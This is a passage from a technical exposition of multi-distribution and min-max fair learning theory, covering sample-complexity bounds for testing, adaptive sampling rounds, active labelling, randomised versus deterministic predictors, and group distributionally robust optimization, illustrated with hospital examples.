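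For d = 1,000, learning takes 100,000 examples and testing takes 1,000,000. Collaboration still saves about nine tenths of the examples that separate learning would need, but the total is ten times what one would hope for. For d = 50, there is no saving, since the difference of 5,000 examples is not meaningful without constants.

Confirming that a predictor is nearly optimal can take more examples than finding it, even with one distribution. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ERM finds a good classifier from about 1,000 examples, while measuring a given classifier's error to within one percentage point takes about 10,000. A learner with one distribution doesn't need this measurement, because the theorem about ERM already guarantees that its output is probably good. With k distributions, the theorem guarantees only that the output is good on half of them.

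The number of extra examples needed depends on the noise rate η. The test in Hanashiro and colleagues' algorithm takes about (η + ε)/ε² examples per hospital. With ε = 0.01, this is 2,600 when η is 25% but only 200 when η is 1%. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the extra testing examples are unavoidable at a constant noise rate, and leave open how the lower bound depends on η.

### Proving that no test is cheaper

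Hanashiro and colleagues define a problem called structured hypothesis testing to show that even a better learner could not avoid the samples that testing requires. The tester receives a fixed classifier f and knows that exactly 25% of labels are wrong, at random. It must answer yes if f's error is at most 25% + ε/12 and no if the error is 25% + ε or more. Either answer is acceptable in between.

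Their hard case for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 can be described as a hospital where one common complaint accounts for 80% of patients and 100 rare conditions share the other 20% equally. The classifier f always answers 0. Either 0 is the right answer for every condition, or 1 is right for ten of the rare conditions, which the tester can't identify in advance. If 0 is always right, f's overall error is 25%. Otherwise, f errs on 75% of patients with those ten conditions, who make up 2% of all patients, and on 25% of the rest, so its overall error is 26%.

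A tester that counts 1s among all the labels must distinguish 25% from 26%, which takes about 1/ε² examples. It can do better by ignoring the common complaint and counting only patients with rare conditions, among whom the share of 1s is 25% in one case and 30% in the other. In general this difference is 1/(2d), so detecting it takes on the order of d² such patients. They make up a fraction 2dε of all patients, so the tester needs about d/ε examples in total. Looking for individual conditions whose labels are mostly 1 isn't much faster, because there are d² rare conditions, and a tester that has seen fewer than d² patients with rare conditions has seen most of those conditions at most once.

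The formal proof gives a lower bound of about 0.1·min(1/ε², d/ε). When d is larger than 1/(2ε), the construction uses only 1/(2ε) of the d dimensions, and the bound becomes 1/ε².

Each of the k hospitals gets its own set of conditions. Either f* is 0 everywhere, or it is 1 for d rare conditions at one unknown hospital. H only has to contain these possibilities, so its VC dimension is still d, even though the exception could be at any of the k hospitals. As in the two-hypothesis example, the tester has to examine every hospital, which takes k·min(1/ε², d/ε) samples.

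These results are about testing, but they also imply a lower bound for learning, because anyone who has a learner can use it to build a tester. The tester runs the learner to get a nearly optimal classifier for each hospital, then compares it with the classifier under test on about 1/ε fresh examples from that hospital. If their error counts are close, it answers yes. The comparison needs so few examples because the learned classifier takes the place of f*. Testing requires k·min(1/ε², d/ε) examples, so the learner's examples plus these k/ε extra ones must total at least that many. When d and 1/ε are both large, k/ε is negligible compared with this bound, so the learner itself must use nearly that many examples.

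The theorem assumes that d and 1/ε are both at least 40 million, because the comparison uses 192·log(6/δ)/ε examples per hospital and the proof has to show that this is small next to the testing bound. The 1,100,000 in the table therefore illustrates how the required number of examples scales, and no theorem proves that figure for 100 hospitals.

### Three benchmarks

When every hospital has exactly 25% noise, there is no doubt about what the learner should aim for. When noise levels vary, Hanashiro and colleagues distinguish three targets for the predictor at hospital i:

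- the known upper bound η_i on the hospital's noise, plus ε;
- the error of f* at its worst hospital, plus ε;
- the error of f* at hospital i itself, plus ε.

The second target is OPT + ε, the usual one in multi-distribution learning. OPT is unknown, so the tests have no fixed error threshold. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for OPT and raises it in steps of ε/2, adding examples as it goes, until at least half of the remaining hospitals pass. An estimate that is too low is safe because any hospital that passes has a low error. The search increases the number of examples only by logarithmic factors, so this target needs about as many as the first.

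The third target is harder. A learner that aims for it needs at least

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) + k√d/ε

examples, up to a constant factor, if the known noise bound is a constant such as 49%.

The extra term arises because classifiers can have the same overall error rates at two hospitals but different room for improvement. Suppose d rare conditions together account for a fraction ε of patients. At hospital A, each patient with a rare condition has the label 1 with probability 46.5%. At hospital B, patients with 46.5% of the rare conditions always have the label 1, and patients with the other rare conditions always have the label 0. A classifier that always answers 0 errs on 46.5% of these patients at either hospital. No classifier can do better at A, but the best classifier at B makes no errors on these patients.

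The learner can't tell A from B by seeing one patient per condition, because the label is 1 with probability 46.5% at both. It has to compare the labels of two patients with the same condition, which always agree at B but only about half the time at A. As in the birthday problem, the first repeats among d equally likely conditions appear after about √d rare cases. Each rare case takes about 1/ε examples to find, so the learner needs about √d/ε examples from every hospital. The first two targets don't need this many here because they don't require the learner to use the extra room for improvement at B.

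With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra term is about 316,000, less than a third of the number of samples needed for testing. It exceeds that number only when d is above 1/ε², which is 10,000 here, and the proof assumes that d is at least 70 billion. The term is of theoretical interest because it separates random noise from Massart noise. For one distribution, both kinds of noise allow the rate d/ε. With several distributions, matching each one's own optimum under Massart noise requires a number of samples that multiplies k by a power of d, however large d is.

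The exponent 1/2 is probably too low. Hanashiro and colleagues expect that more elaborate constructions, which make even pairs of labels uninformative, could raise it. But this approach can't reach the dk/ε of separate learning, because the learner has to find only one condition whose labels lean towards 1. If the weakest possible lean is 51%, some fixed number C of repeats is enough to detect it. Getting C patients with the same condition takes about d^(1 − 1/C) rare cases, which grows more slowly than d for any fixed C. When k is large, the number of samples needed for the third target lies between k√d/ε and dk/ε.

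All the algorithms in this comparison return a separate predictor for each hospital. The lower bounds also apply to a learner that must return one shared predictor, since it could give the same predictor to every hospital. Whether a shared predictor can achieve the matching upper bounds is still open.

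## Adaptive sampling and fixed datasets

The algorithms that reach d + k all use some data to decide where to get more. A learner that fixes its sample sizes in advance can't match them. Suppose 49 of 50 hospitals see only routine patients, whom every hypothesis labels correctly, while one hospital also sees patients with d rare conditions that H can label in every possible way. Learning to label that hospital's patients takes about d/ε examples. The learner doesn't know which hospital is the hard one, so it has to take about d/ε examples from each, or dk/ε in total. If the hard hospital's labels are close to coin tosses, learning them takes about d/ε² examples, and the same argument gives dk/ε².

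An adaptive learner needs only about (d + k)/ε examples for this problem. It draws about 1/ε from each of the k hospitals, uses them to locate the rare conditions, and collects another d/ε where those conditions occur.

Haghtalab and colleagues, who in 2025 described the dk/ε bound as folklore, point out that adaptivity causes delays, because the learner has to wait for one batch of data before it can request the next. They measure this delay in rounds. In each round, the learner chooses how many examples to request from each hospital before it sees any of that round's data.

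### Rounds in the realizable setting

Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm for r rounds needs (k^(2/r)·d + k)/ε examples, and no algorithm can do better than about k^(1/r)·d/ε.

Both exponents come from counting failures. Suppose each round's hypothesis fails at no more than a fraction p of the hospitals it was trained on. By Markov's inequality, learning the mixture of those hospitals to an error of about pε ensures this, and it takes d/(pε) examples. A personalised learner trains next on the hospitals where the hypothesis failed, as in the halving algorithm (where p = 1/2). After r rounds about k·p^r hospitals remain, so p just under k^(−1/r) leaves none. A shared predictor takes a vote of the r hypotheses, which can be wrong at a hospital once half of them fail there. Preventing this at every hospital requires p^(r/2) < 1/k, so p has to be about k^(−2/r).

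Three rounds already help a great deal. Take k = 10,000 and let each hypothesis fail at no more than 0.5% of its hospitals.

1. Train the first hypothesis on all the hospitals equally.
2. Train the second on a mixture that gives half of its weight to the hospitals where the first one failed.
3. Train the third on the hospitals where exactly one of the first two failed.

The fraction of hospitals where at least two of the three hypotheses fail is then at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.0075%, or less than one hospital in 10,000. The majority vote is therefore good at every hospital. Each hypothesis must reach an error of ε/400 on its mixture, so training takes about 1,200·d/ε examples, compared with 10,000·d/ε for a single round. In general, three rounds take about d√k/ε examples.

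### Why two rounds are worse than three

The lower bound uses parity functions. An input is a string of d bits, such as the results of d yes-or-no tests. Each hypothesis has its own list of relevant tests and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are positive. If we add two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, their labels add in the same way. A learner with some labelled strings can therefore compute the label of every sum of those strings, but it has no information about the label of any other string.

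Each hospital's patients are spread evenly over a subspace, which is a set of strings closed under this addition. If the subspace has dimension m, the learner must see m independent strings to know all the labels in the subspace. With fewer, the learner has to guess the labels of at least half of the patients. Haghtalab and colleagues choose the subspaces so that the labels at one hospital carry no information about those at another.

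They also give the hospitals very different dimensions. With k = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, one hospital could have dimension 300,000, another 100 hospitals dimension 3,000 each, and the remaining 9,899 dimension 30 each. Each group's total dimension is about 300,000, so no group is much harder than another for a learner that knows which hospital is which.

A learner without this knowledge can get it in stages. It first draws 50 examples from every hospital. Where the dimension is 30, some of these strings are sums of others, which reveals the dimension, and the learner now knows every label there. At the other 101 hospitals, the 50 strings are almost certainly independent whether the dimension is 3,000 or 300,000, so the learner can't tell which hospital is the hardest. It then draws about 3,000 examples from each of the 101, which settles the 100 hospitals where the dimension is 3,000, and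 finally 300,000 from the one that remains. This takes three rounds of sampling, so a learner limited to two has to skip a stage.

| Learner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | 50 from each of 10,000 | 3,000 from each of 101 | 300,000 from one | 1.1 million |
| Two rounds, skipping the middle stage | 50 from each of 10,000 | 300,000 from each of 101 | – | 31 million |
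| Two rounds, skipping the first stage | 3,000 from each of 10,000 | 300,000 from one | – | 30 million |
| One round | 300,000 from each of 10,000 | – | – | 3 billion |

These totals are for a fixed accuracy of about 1%. For smaller ε, the usual factor of 1/ε comes from adding routine patients until only a fraction 100ε of all patients are informative. For r rounds, the construction uses r + 1 levels of dimension, each k^(1/r) times the one below.

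The formal theorem is weaker than the table. It requires d to be at least of order k·log k, and it divides the bound by r·log² k. For two rounds and k = 10,000, that divisor is about 170, while √k is only 100, so the theorem rules out nothing at this size.

### Rounds in the agnostic setting

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues collects new examples throughout a game of about ln k/ε² rounds. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 3,700 rounds, ignoring constants.

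Haghtalab and colleagues reduce the number of data requests by having the learner request extra examples in advance. The learner collects a multiple of what each hospital's highest weight so far requires, along with the examples it will need to check later hypotheses. It then continues without new data until the weights require more examples than it has. If it makes a new request whenever any single hospital runs short, the number of requests is at most about k·log k, since each hospital's highest weight can double only log₂ k times as it rises from 1/k to 1. A better rule is based on the variance of the whole estimate, so a slight shortage at one hospital doesn't matter. This reduces the number of requests to about √k, or 100 for 10,000 hospitals, while the total sample size stays near (d + k)/ε².

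The square root comes from the earlier bound on S, the sum of the hospitals' largest weights. Up to logarithmic factors, only about √k hospitals can ever reach a weight of 1/√k, and each triggers only a few orders. Hospitals with smaller weights trigger an order only when many of them have grown together. The logarithmic factors include the eighth power from the bound on S, so 100 is not a literal count.

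Haghtalab and colleagues study an abstract optimisation problem to see whether the agnostic setting needs more rounds than the realizable one. Let f(w) be the lowest error that any hypothesis achieves on the mixture with weights w. This function is concave, and its maximum is the value of the game. In the abstract problem, f can be any concave function with values between 0 and 1. The optimiser has to find a point where f is within ε of its maximum, but it can get the value and slope of f only at mixtures that its stores cover. Enlarging the stores takes a new round.

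Their hard function contains a hidden chain of m hospitals. The optimiser can identify the next hospital in the chain only after giving all the earlier ones a weight above 1/m². It could try to guess later hospitals by giving many hospitals that much weight at once, but a total budget of s times the minimum covers only about s·m² of them. If that is far below k, the guesses almost always miss, and the optimiser finds about one hospital per round. When ε is at most of order 1/k and s is constant, the optimiser therefore needs about √k rounds under the simple reordering rule and k^(1/4) under the variance rule, or 100 and 10 for k = 10,000. For exponentially small ε, the variance rule needs about √k rounds, which matches the algorithm.

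The result applies to learners that use data only to find the best hypothesis on a mixture and to measure errors, and that also identify the hardest mixture. Most known algorithms fit this description, but the result doesn't prove that learning takes this many rounds, because real examples contain more information than a value and a slope. Peng's algorithm uses examples to remove hypotheses from the class, so it may escape the bound, although in its present form it takes many rounds. Nobody has shown that the hard functions correspond to learning problems in which the examples provide no extra information. Whether (d + k)/ε² examples and a polylogarithmic number of rounds are possible together is still open.

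### Data that somebody has already collected

Most work on min-max fairness starts from a fixed dataset. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) note in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* that two earlier training methods take the training set as given and that their guarantees assume it is large. For a fixed dataset, the relevant bound is dk/ε², regardless of the training algorithm.

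In the earlier example with 50 hospitals and d = 100, an adaptive learner gets within 5 percentage points of OPT with 60,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. If somebody has already collected the same number, 1,200 from each hospital, the general guarantee is only to get within √(100/1,200), or about 29 points, of OPT. This is the worst case over all problems. A particular dataset may do much better, especially if no hospital is much harder than the rest, but the learner can't assume this in advance.

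An adaptive algorithm can still run on stored data by sampling from it as if the examples were new. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted their 2022 algorithm this way. Resampling changes how often training uses each example, but it can't add information about a hospital with too few examples.

Shekhar and colleagues instead build the training set as they go. In one of their simulations, the two classes are twice as far apart in one group as in the other. Accuracy for the worse-off group was highest when only about 23% of the training data came from the easier group, a share that could not have been inferred from the group sizes. Their algorithm keeps a minimum number of examples from each group and otherwise samples the group whose loss could plausibly be highest. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, 2020) uses a similar rule, drawing the next example from the group that is currently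 worst off. Neither rule distinguishes a group that needs more data from one with noisy labels, so much of the sampling budget can go to a hospital with an unreliable test.

### Paying for labels

In some applications, examples are plentiful but labelling them is expensive. A hospital may have millions of scans but few radiologists to read them. Zhang and Zhou let the learner see unlabelled examples and choose which ones to have labelled, and only the labelled ones count toward the sample complexity.

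The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that could still be the best one. It requests a patient's label only when these hypotheses disagree, and otherwise uses their common answer. It works in stages, each halving the target error. A stage with target error e takes about (d + k)/e examples, but the remaining hypotheses disagree on only about a fraction θe of them. The disagreement coefficient θ is 2 for thresholds on evenly spread inputs and can be as large as 1/ε. Each stage therefore needs about θ(d + k) labels, and there are about log(1/ε) stages. With d = 100, k = 50, θ = 2 and ε = 0.001, this is about 2,100 labels instead of 150,000.

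This works when OPT is at most ε/100. With more noise, the learner also needs about k·OPT/ε² labels, and Zhang and Zhou prove that proper learners can't avoid them. Unlike with a single distribution, the learner may need labels for points on which two hypotheses agree. Suppose h₁ is perfect at hospital A, while h₂ errs on 20% of patients there. At hospital B they disagree about 10% of patients, and h₂ is right about all of these. If the answers they share are wrong for 5% of B's patients, the worst errors are 15% for h₁ and 20% for h₂, so h₁ is better. If they are wrong for 15%, the worst errors are 25% and 20%, so h₂ is better. The labels for patients on whom they agree matter because the shared errors at B change h₁'s worst error but not h₂'s.

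### When the differences are large

All these bounds are for the hardest problem of a given size. In *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023) instead fix the problem and study how quickly a learner with finitely many hypotheses finds the best one. If the learner takes n examples from every hospital, its chance of choosing a hypothesis whose worst-case error is Δ above the best falls roughly as e^(−nΔ²). Doubling the data roughly squares this probability, so even a non-adaptive plan does well once n is large enough. Their proof requires n to be at least 64·ln k/Δ² for k hospitals, which is about 25,000 examples per hospital for 50 hospitals and a gap of 10 percentage points.

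Their adaptive algorithm takes the hypotheses one at a time and looks for the hospital where each does worst. Suppose a hypothesis is 5 percentage points worse than the best one. It errs on 30% of patients at one hospital, 25% at another and 10% at the remaining 48. Ignoring constants, sampling all 50 equally takes 50/0.05², or 20,000 examples, to rule it out. The adaptive algorithm soon stops sampling the 48 easy hospitals and needs about 2,000. However, equal sampling tests every hypothesis on the same examples, while the adaptive algorithm may need new ones for each, so its advantage can disappear when there are many hypotheses.

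### Sources with different prices

Sample complexity counts every example equally, but data from some hospitals may cost more. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example in which planners have $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state population. The planners learn whether a person is active only after paying for the measurement.

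They should maximise the effective sample size, which is the number of measurements divided by

Σ_z q(z)²/p(z),

where q(z) is the share of group z in the state and p(z) is its share in the collected data. The divisor is 1 when the shares match and larger otherwise. Spending everything at the urban clinic buys 1,000 measurements with an effective size of only 346. The rural clinic gives 500 measurements that count in full. The best plan buys 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, for an effective size of about 529. The planners then average within each group and weight the averages by the state's shares, since a plain average would be biased.

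For prediction, Harding and colleagues bound the excess error in terms of the VC dimension divided by the same effective sample size. Their sampling plan is fixed in advance, but the non-adaptive lower bounds don't apply because the plan targets one known mixture of groups rather than the worst case. It also assumes that the planners know each group's share of each source, and that each group has the same distribution in every source.

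Adaptive sampling can help when the goal is to reduce worst-case error. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) uses records of decisions made under some rules to estimate how well several other rules would perform. With a budget of 1,500, a plan fixed after an initial sample had a worst-case error of 0.034. An adaptive method reduced this to 0.025, and simply recalculating the plan as data came in gave 0.024.

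## Randomised and deterministic predictors

The algorithms that reach (d + k)/ε² return a probability distribution F over hypotheses, namely the ones that the learner played in the game. Their guarantee concerns an average over F. At every hospital i,

the average of err(f, D_i), over hypotheses f drawn from F, is at most OPT + ε.

The hospitals can use F by drawing a new hypothesis for every patient, or by drawing one at the start and keeping it.

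### Drawing for every patient or drawing once

Suppose OPT + ε is 10%. If the hospitals make a new random draw for every patient, each new patient has at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer, whichever hospital they attend. Over 10,000 patients, the share of wrong answers at a hospital will rarely exceed 10% by more than one percentage point. However, the answers aren't repeatable. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, note that randomness at prediction time complicates auditing and reproducibility, and that two identical people can receive different predictions.

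If the hospitals draw a single hypothesis, the guarantee is much weaker. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) derive it in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the error at a given hospital exceeds 2k times its average is at most 1/(2k), so the chance that this happens at any of the k hospitals is at most 1/2. With probability at least 1/2, the hypothesis therefore has an error of at most 2k·(OPT + ε) at every hospital. With 50 hospitals, this limit is 1,000% when OPT + ε is 10%, and it falls below 100%, the largest possible error, only when OPT + ε is below 1%.

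With a single distribution, drawing one hypothesis from F does little harm. Its excess error over the best hypothesis in H is never negative, so if the excess averages ε, at least half of the draws have an excess of at most 2ε. With several distributions, a hypothesis can be far better than OPT at one hospital and far worse at another, and these differences can cancel in the average over F.

Larsen and colleagues give an example in which the factor of k does occur. In hospital terms, each of 50 hospitals sees only patients with a single condition, which differs from hospital to hospital, and the correct label is always 1. Hypothesis h_i outputs 0 for the condition at hospital i and 1 for all the others. F picks one of the 50 hypotheses with equal probability. If F draws a new hypothesis for each patient, every hospital has an error of 2%. If F draws one hypothesis and uses it for all patients,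 one hospital has an error of 100% and the other 49 have no errors. Drawing again only changes which hospital has the errors.

If H contains only these 50 hypotheses, OPT is 100%, so every predictor satisfies the guarantee. Adding the hypothesis that always answers 1 to H lowers OPT to zero. F then satisfies the guarantee with ε = 2%, even though every hypothesis in F still has 100% error on some distribution.

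A majority vote of the 50 hypotheses is right about every patient. A deterministic predictor therefore doesn't have to be in F, or even in H, and this greatly affects the number of samples needed.

### Choosing one member of H

Zhang and colleagues prove that proper learners, which output a single member of H, can lose the whole saving from adaptive sampling. For every d ≥ 2·log₂(8k) and ε < 1/100, they construct a class of VC dimension at most d, k distributions and a loss function such that any proper learner with a success probability above 3/4 needs, on average, at least

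dk/(240,000·ε²)

examples.

Their class has one good hypothesis, h*, and k equally large groups of slightly bad ones. On each example, a hypothesis has a random loss of 1 or −1. For h*, the two values are equally likely at every hospital. The same is true for a member of group i, except at hospital i, where its expected loss is 8ε. Only h* comes within ε of the best worst-case loss, so the learner has to find it.

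Only data from hospital i can distinguish h* from the members of group i. Ruling out one member takes about 1/ε² examples. But the group has about 2^d/k members, and if the learner draws far fewer than d/ε² examples from hospital i, some members will look as good as h* by chance. The learner therefore needs about d/ε² examples from each of the k hospitals.

A randomised predictor solves the same problem without any data. If it draws uniformly from the whole class, the chance of getting a member of group i is below 1/k, so its expected loss at hospital i is below 8ε/k, which is at most ε when k ≥ 8. As with the 50 conditions, each hypothesis does badly at one hospital, but a random draw is unlikely to pick one that does badly at any given hospital.

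For d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.005, the lower bound is only 833 examples, so it is also useful mainly for showing how the sample size scales. Learning each distribution separately takes about dk/ε² examples and returns a member of H. This settles the worst-case rate for proper learners up to logarithmic factors, and choosing samples adaptively doesn't improve it.

The abstract of the 2024 conference version by Zhang and colleagues described this result as the necessity of randomisation, while the 2025 revision calls it the necessity of improper learning. The later wording is more accurate. In their construction the loss equals the hypothesis's output, so the deterministic predictor that always outputs −1, which is not in H, beats every member of H.

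### Why deterministic predictors are hard to compute

An improper learner may return any fixed function, so it could try a majority vote over functions in F. Voting works in the realizable setting, but otherwise it can double the error. Larsen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no other efficient method works in general.

Their proof starts from discrepancy minimisation, the problem of colouring n items red or blue so that each of n given sets of items is split as evenly as possible. In 2011 Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some colouring splits every set exactly in half from cases where every colouring leaves a set in which one colour outnumbers the other by at least c√n, for a fixed constant c.

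This becomes a learning problem if each item is a medical condition and each set is replaced by a pair of hospitals. Both hospitals see only the conditions in the set, each equally often. The correct label is always 1 at the positive hospital and always 0 at the negative one. A fixed predictor that answers 1 for 70% of the set's conditions has an error of 30% at the positive hospital and 70% at the negative one. It must answer 1 for exactly half of the conditions to keep both errors at 50%.

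Three conditions with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} give six hospitals, two for each set. Any fixed predictor must give two of the conditions the same answer, so the two hospitals that see those conditions have errors of 0% and 100%. With four conditions and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, alternating answers give an error of 50% at all eight hospitals. It is easy to tell which kind of problem one has when every set is a pair, but not when the sets are larger.

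Suppose that an efficient learner could always return a deterministic predictor within ε of OPT, and that H includes every possible labelling of the n conditions. If an exact split exists, OPT is 50%, so the learner's predictor has a worst error of at most 50% + ε. If none exists, every deterministic predictor has an error of at least 50% + c/(2√n) at some hospital. For ε below c/(2√n), computing the predictor's worst error would show which case holds and so solve an NP-hard problem. A coin toss has an error of 50% at every hospital and requires no computation.

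The theorem assumes that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems. Under this assumption, a learner that outputs a deterministic predictor needs more than polynomial time, either to train or to make predictions, as d, k and 1/ε all grow. This holds for linear classifiers and every other class in which one can efficiently find a large shattered set. It holds even if ERM is easy and the learner knows all the distributions exactly, so more data would not help.

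The construction has an OPT of at least 50%, but Larsen and colleagues adapt it to smaller values by adding routine patients whose label is 1 everywhere. They can then use at most on the order of (OPT/ε)² conditions. For a fixed ε, the hard problems shrink as OPT falls and disappear at OPT = 0, where efficient algorithms with deterministic outputs exist.

### Distributions that agree about labels

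The hardness proof relies on hospitals that give the same condition opposite labels. If all hospitals labelled each condition the same way, every condition would have one best answer, and a predictor could give that answer without trading accuracy at one hospital for accuracy at another.

Larsen and colleagues call distributions label-consistent if, for every input, the probability of the label 1 is the same under all of them. The hospitals may still see very different patients, the labels may be noisy, and the best rule may lie outside H. But hospitals that use different diagnostic criteria violate this condition. Two hospitals that see the same kinds of patients also violate it if one uses a reliable test and the other an unreliable one, because the same patient is then more likely to get the label 1 at one of them.

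For label-consistent distributions, they convert any randomised learner into one with a deterministic output.

1. Run the randomised learner with accuracy ε/2 to get F.
2. Draw on the order of ln²(k/(εδ))/ε² further examples from each hospital. Wherever the labels of an input clearly lean one way, fix the more common label as the answer for that input.
3. For every other input, draw a separate hypothesis from F and keep its answer for that input permanently.

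The third step, called rounding, draws once per input instead of once for all inputs, so a hospital's error is the sum of many independent contributions. Suppose each hospital in the 50-hypothesis example saw 10,000 equally common conditions instead of one, and h_i was wrong about all the conditions at hospital i. Each fixed answer would have a 2% chance of being wrong, and a hospital's error would typically be within about 0.14 percentage points of 2%.

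Rounding fails when each hospital sees only one condition. Each hospital then has a 2% chance of getting the wrong answer for all its patients, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 does. The second step therefore handles frequent inputs separately. In this case, a modest number of examples from each hospital is enough to identify the right label.

Every input, including those of intermediate frequency, can be handled either by rounding, which fixes its answer at random, or by finding its more common label. Let p be an input's frequency at a hospital, and let β be the distance between its probability of the label 1 and one half. Rounding the input adds at most β²p² to the variance of the hospital's error. Because the frequencies add up to 1, the total variance is at most the largest β²p. Rounding is therefore safe, up to logarithms, for inputs with β²p below ε². For the remaining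 inputs, finding the more common label takes about 1/β² occurrences of the input. This requires about 1/(β²p) examples from the hospital, which is at most 1/ε².

For 50 hospitals and ε = δ = 0.05, with logarithmic factors included, the second step has to catch every input that always has the same label and occurs in more than about one patient in 6,600. An input whose labels split 55 to 45 matters only if it occurs in more than 1.5% of patients, because a wrong answer there adds less to the error.

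The second step works across hospitals because of label consistency. The more common label at one hospital is the best prediction at all of them, so no hypothesis in F can do better on these inputs at any hospital.

The additional data come to k·ln²(k/(εδ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor. Applying the conversion to the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues therefore keeps the total at (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. These factors can be large. In the example with 50 hospitals, they multiply k/ε² by 98, which raises 20,000 examples to about 2 million.

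Storing a separate random choice for every possible input would be impractical. Larsen and colleagues instead store F and a hash function, which turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The predictor compares this number with the share of F that outputs 1 to make its prediction. For the 50 hospitals, the hash function needs fewer than 20 random coefficients. The proof assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite, which is true of anything a computer can store, and the running time grows only with the logarithm of that number.

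If the input includes the hospital's identity, label consistency holds automatically, because no two hospitals share an input. Adding the identity doesn't change the VC dimension or OPT of hypotheses that ignore it, so the conversion applies. The computational obstacle therefore arises only for predictors that must give the same answer at hospitals that label the same input differently.

### What is still open

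When labels conflict, nobody knows whether a deterministic, improper learner with unlimited computing time can succeed with about (d + k)/ε² examples. The dk/ε² bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only predictors in H. The hardness theorem doesn't rule it out either, because a learner with unlimited time could try every labelling of the conditions. In February 2026, Hanashiro and colleagues still described the optimal strategies as inherently randomised, and no later paper appears to settle the question.

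Progress since 2024 has come in related problems with one underlying distribution, where labels can't conflict. One is multicalibration, which requires that, among the people in each group who receive a predicted probability of, say, 30%, about 30% have the label 1. All algorithms with the optimal sample complexity, about 1/ε³, were randomised until Noarov and Roth achieved the same rate with a deterministic predictor.

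*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that fixing a randomised predictor's random choices to make it deterministic can ruin its calibration. The difficulty is again frequent inputs. In the paper's example, two inputs are equally common, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A randomised predictor gives the 0 input a prediction of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the 1 input. Exactly a third of the cases predicted 1/3 have the label 1, as do exactly two thirds of those predicted 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each input permanently gets one of the two predictions, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

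Splitting inputs into frequent and rare ones doesn't work here either, because at the optimal sample size, inputs with frequencies between about ε³ and ε are too common to round and too rare to estimate accurately. Noarov and Roth handle these inputs by computing a confidence interval for each input's label frequency and restricting the randomised predictor to values near that interval before rounding it. This leaves less randomness in the predictions for inputs that appear more often in the data.

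*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* adapts the rounding to overlapping groups. In some such problems, deterministic predictors may still need more samples than randomised ones. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves a separate lower bound for deterministic predictors under a related requirement. The tests in that proof tie deterministic predictors more closely to a known baseline than the paper's argument for randomised predictors does.

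### Deploying one fixed network

A deterministic neural network with fixed weights is a single member of the class defined by its architecture. The general guarantee for choosing one such network is therefore the one for proper learners, with a sample complexity of dk/ε². The (d + k)/ε² theorem covers a predictor that picks one of many networks at random for every query. In the earlier example with 50 hospitals and ε = 0.05, the game lasts about 6,300 rounds, so the developer would have to keep up to 6,300 networks. Rounding with a hash function makes the answers repeatable but still requires all the networks.

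Keeping only one of the networks, drawn at random, brings back the factor of 2k. The last network of the game has no such bound, because the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds. The developer can test the chosen network on fresh data from every distribution and reject it if it fails. But as the example with 50 conditions shows, all 6,300 networks may fail even if their mixture is good on every distribution.

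The problem is easier if the networks output probabilities and the loss is convex, such as log loss. Averaging the outputs of all the networks then gives a fixed predictor whose loss at each hospital is no larger than the networks' average loss there. This follows from Jensen's inequality and doesn't require label consistency. The guarantee doesn't extend to error rates, because turning the averaged probabilities into yes-or-no answers is the same as, or close to, taking a vote.

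The averaged predictor is also still a collection of networks, because averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their outputs. A developer could train a single network to imitate the average, but its loss at each hospital would depend on how well it imitates the average on that hospital's patients, which none of these theorems bounds.

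## Group distributionally robust optimization

If the loss is convex in the parameters, as log loss is for a linear model, the learner can average the parameter vectors from all rounds of the game instead of averaging the models' outputs. This gives a single model whose loss at each hospital is at most the average loss of the original models there. The theory of group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) mostly covers this convex case, but its best-known applications are neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

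Write θ for the parameters, which come from a set Θ, and L_i(θ) for the expected loss of θ on D_i. The objective is

min_θ max_i L_i(θ) = min_θ max_w (w₁·L₁(θ) + … + w_k·L_k(θ)),

where w ranges over all mixtures of the groups. This is again the game between a learner and an adversary, except that the learner now moves θ a small step along a gradient instead of searching H for the best hypothesis.

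### The online algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues updates θ and w in turn. In each step, the learner

1. picks a group i at random and draws one example from it;
2. raises w_i according to the loss on that example, using Hedge;
3. moves θ against the gradient of the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to w_i.

The 2019 language-modelling algorithm instead selected the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, an approach that Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual update also let them prove convergence for convex losses, and its running time differs from that of ordinary gradient descent by less than 5%.

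### Rates for convex losses

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, its gradient has length at most G, and D measures the size of Θ. Sagawa and colleagues' proof then gives a sample complexity of order k²(G²D² + log k)/ε². The factor k² comes from picking groups uniformly. The learner samples each group only 1/k of the time, so it has to multiply the sampled losses and gradients by k, and the error bound grows with the length of the scaled-up gradients.

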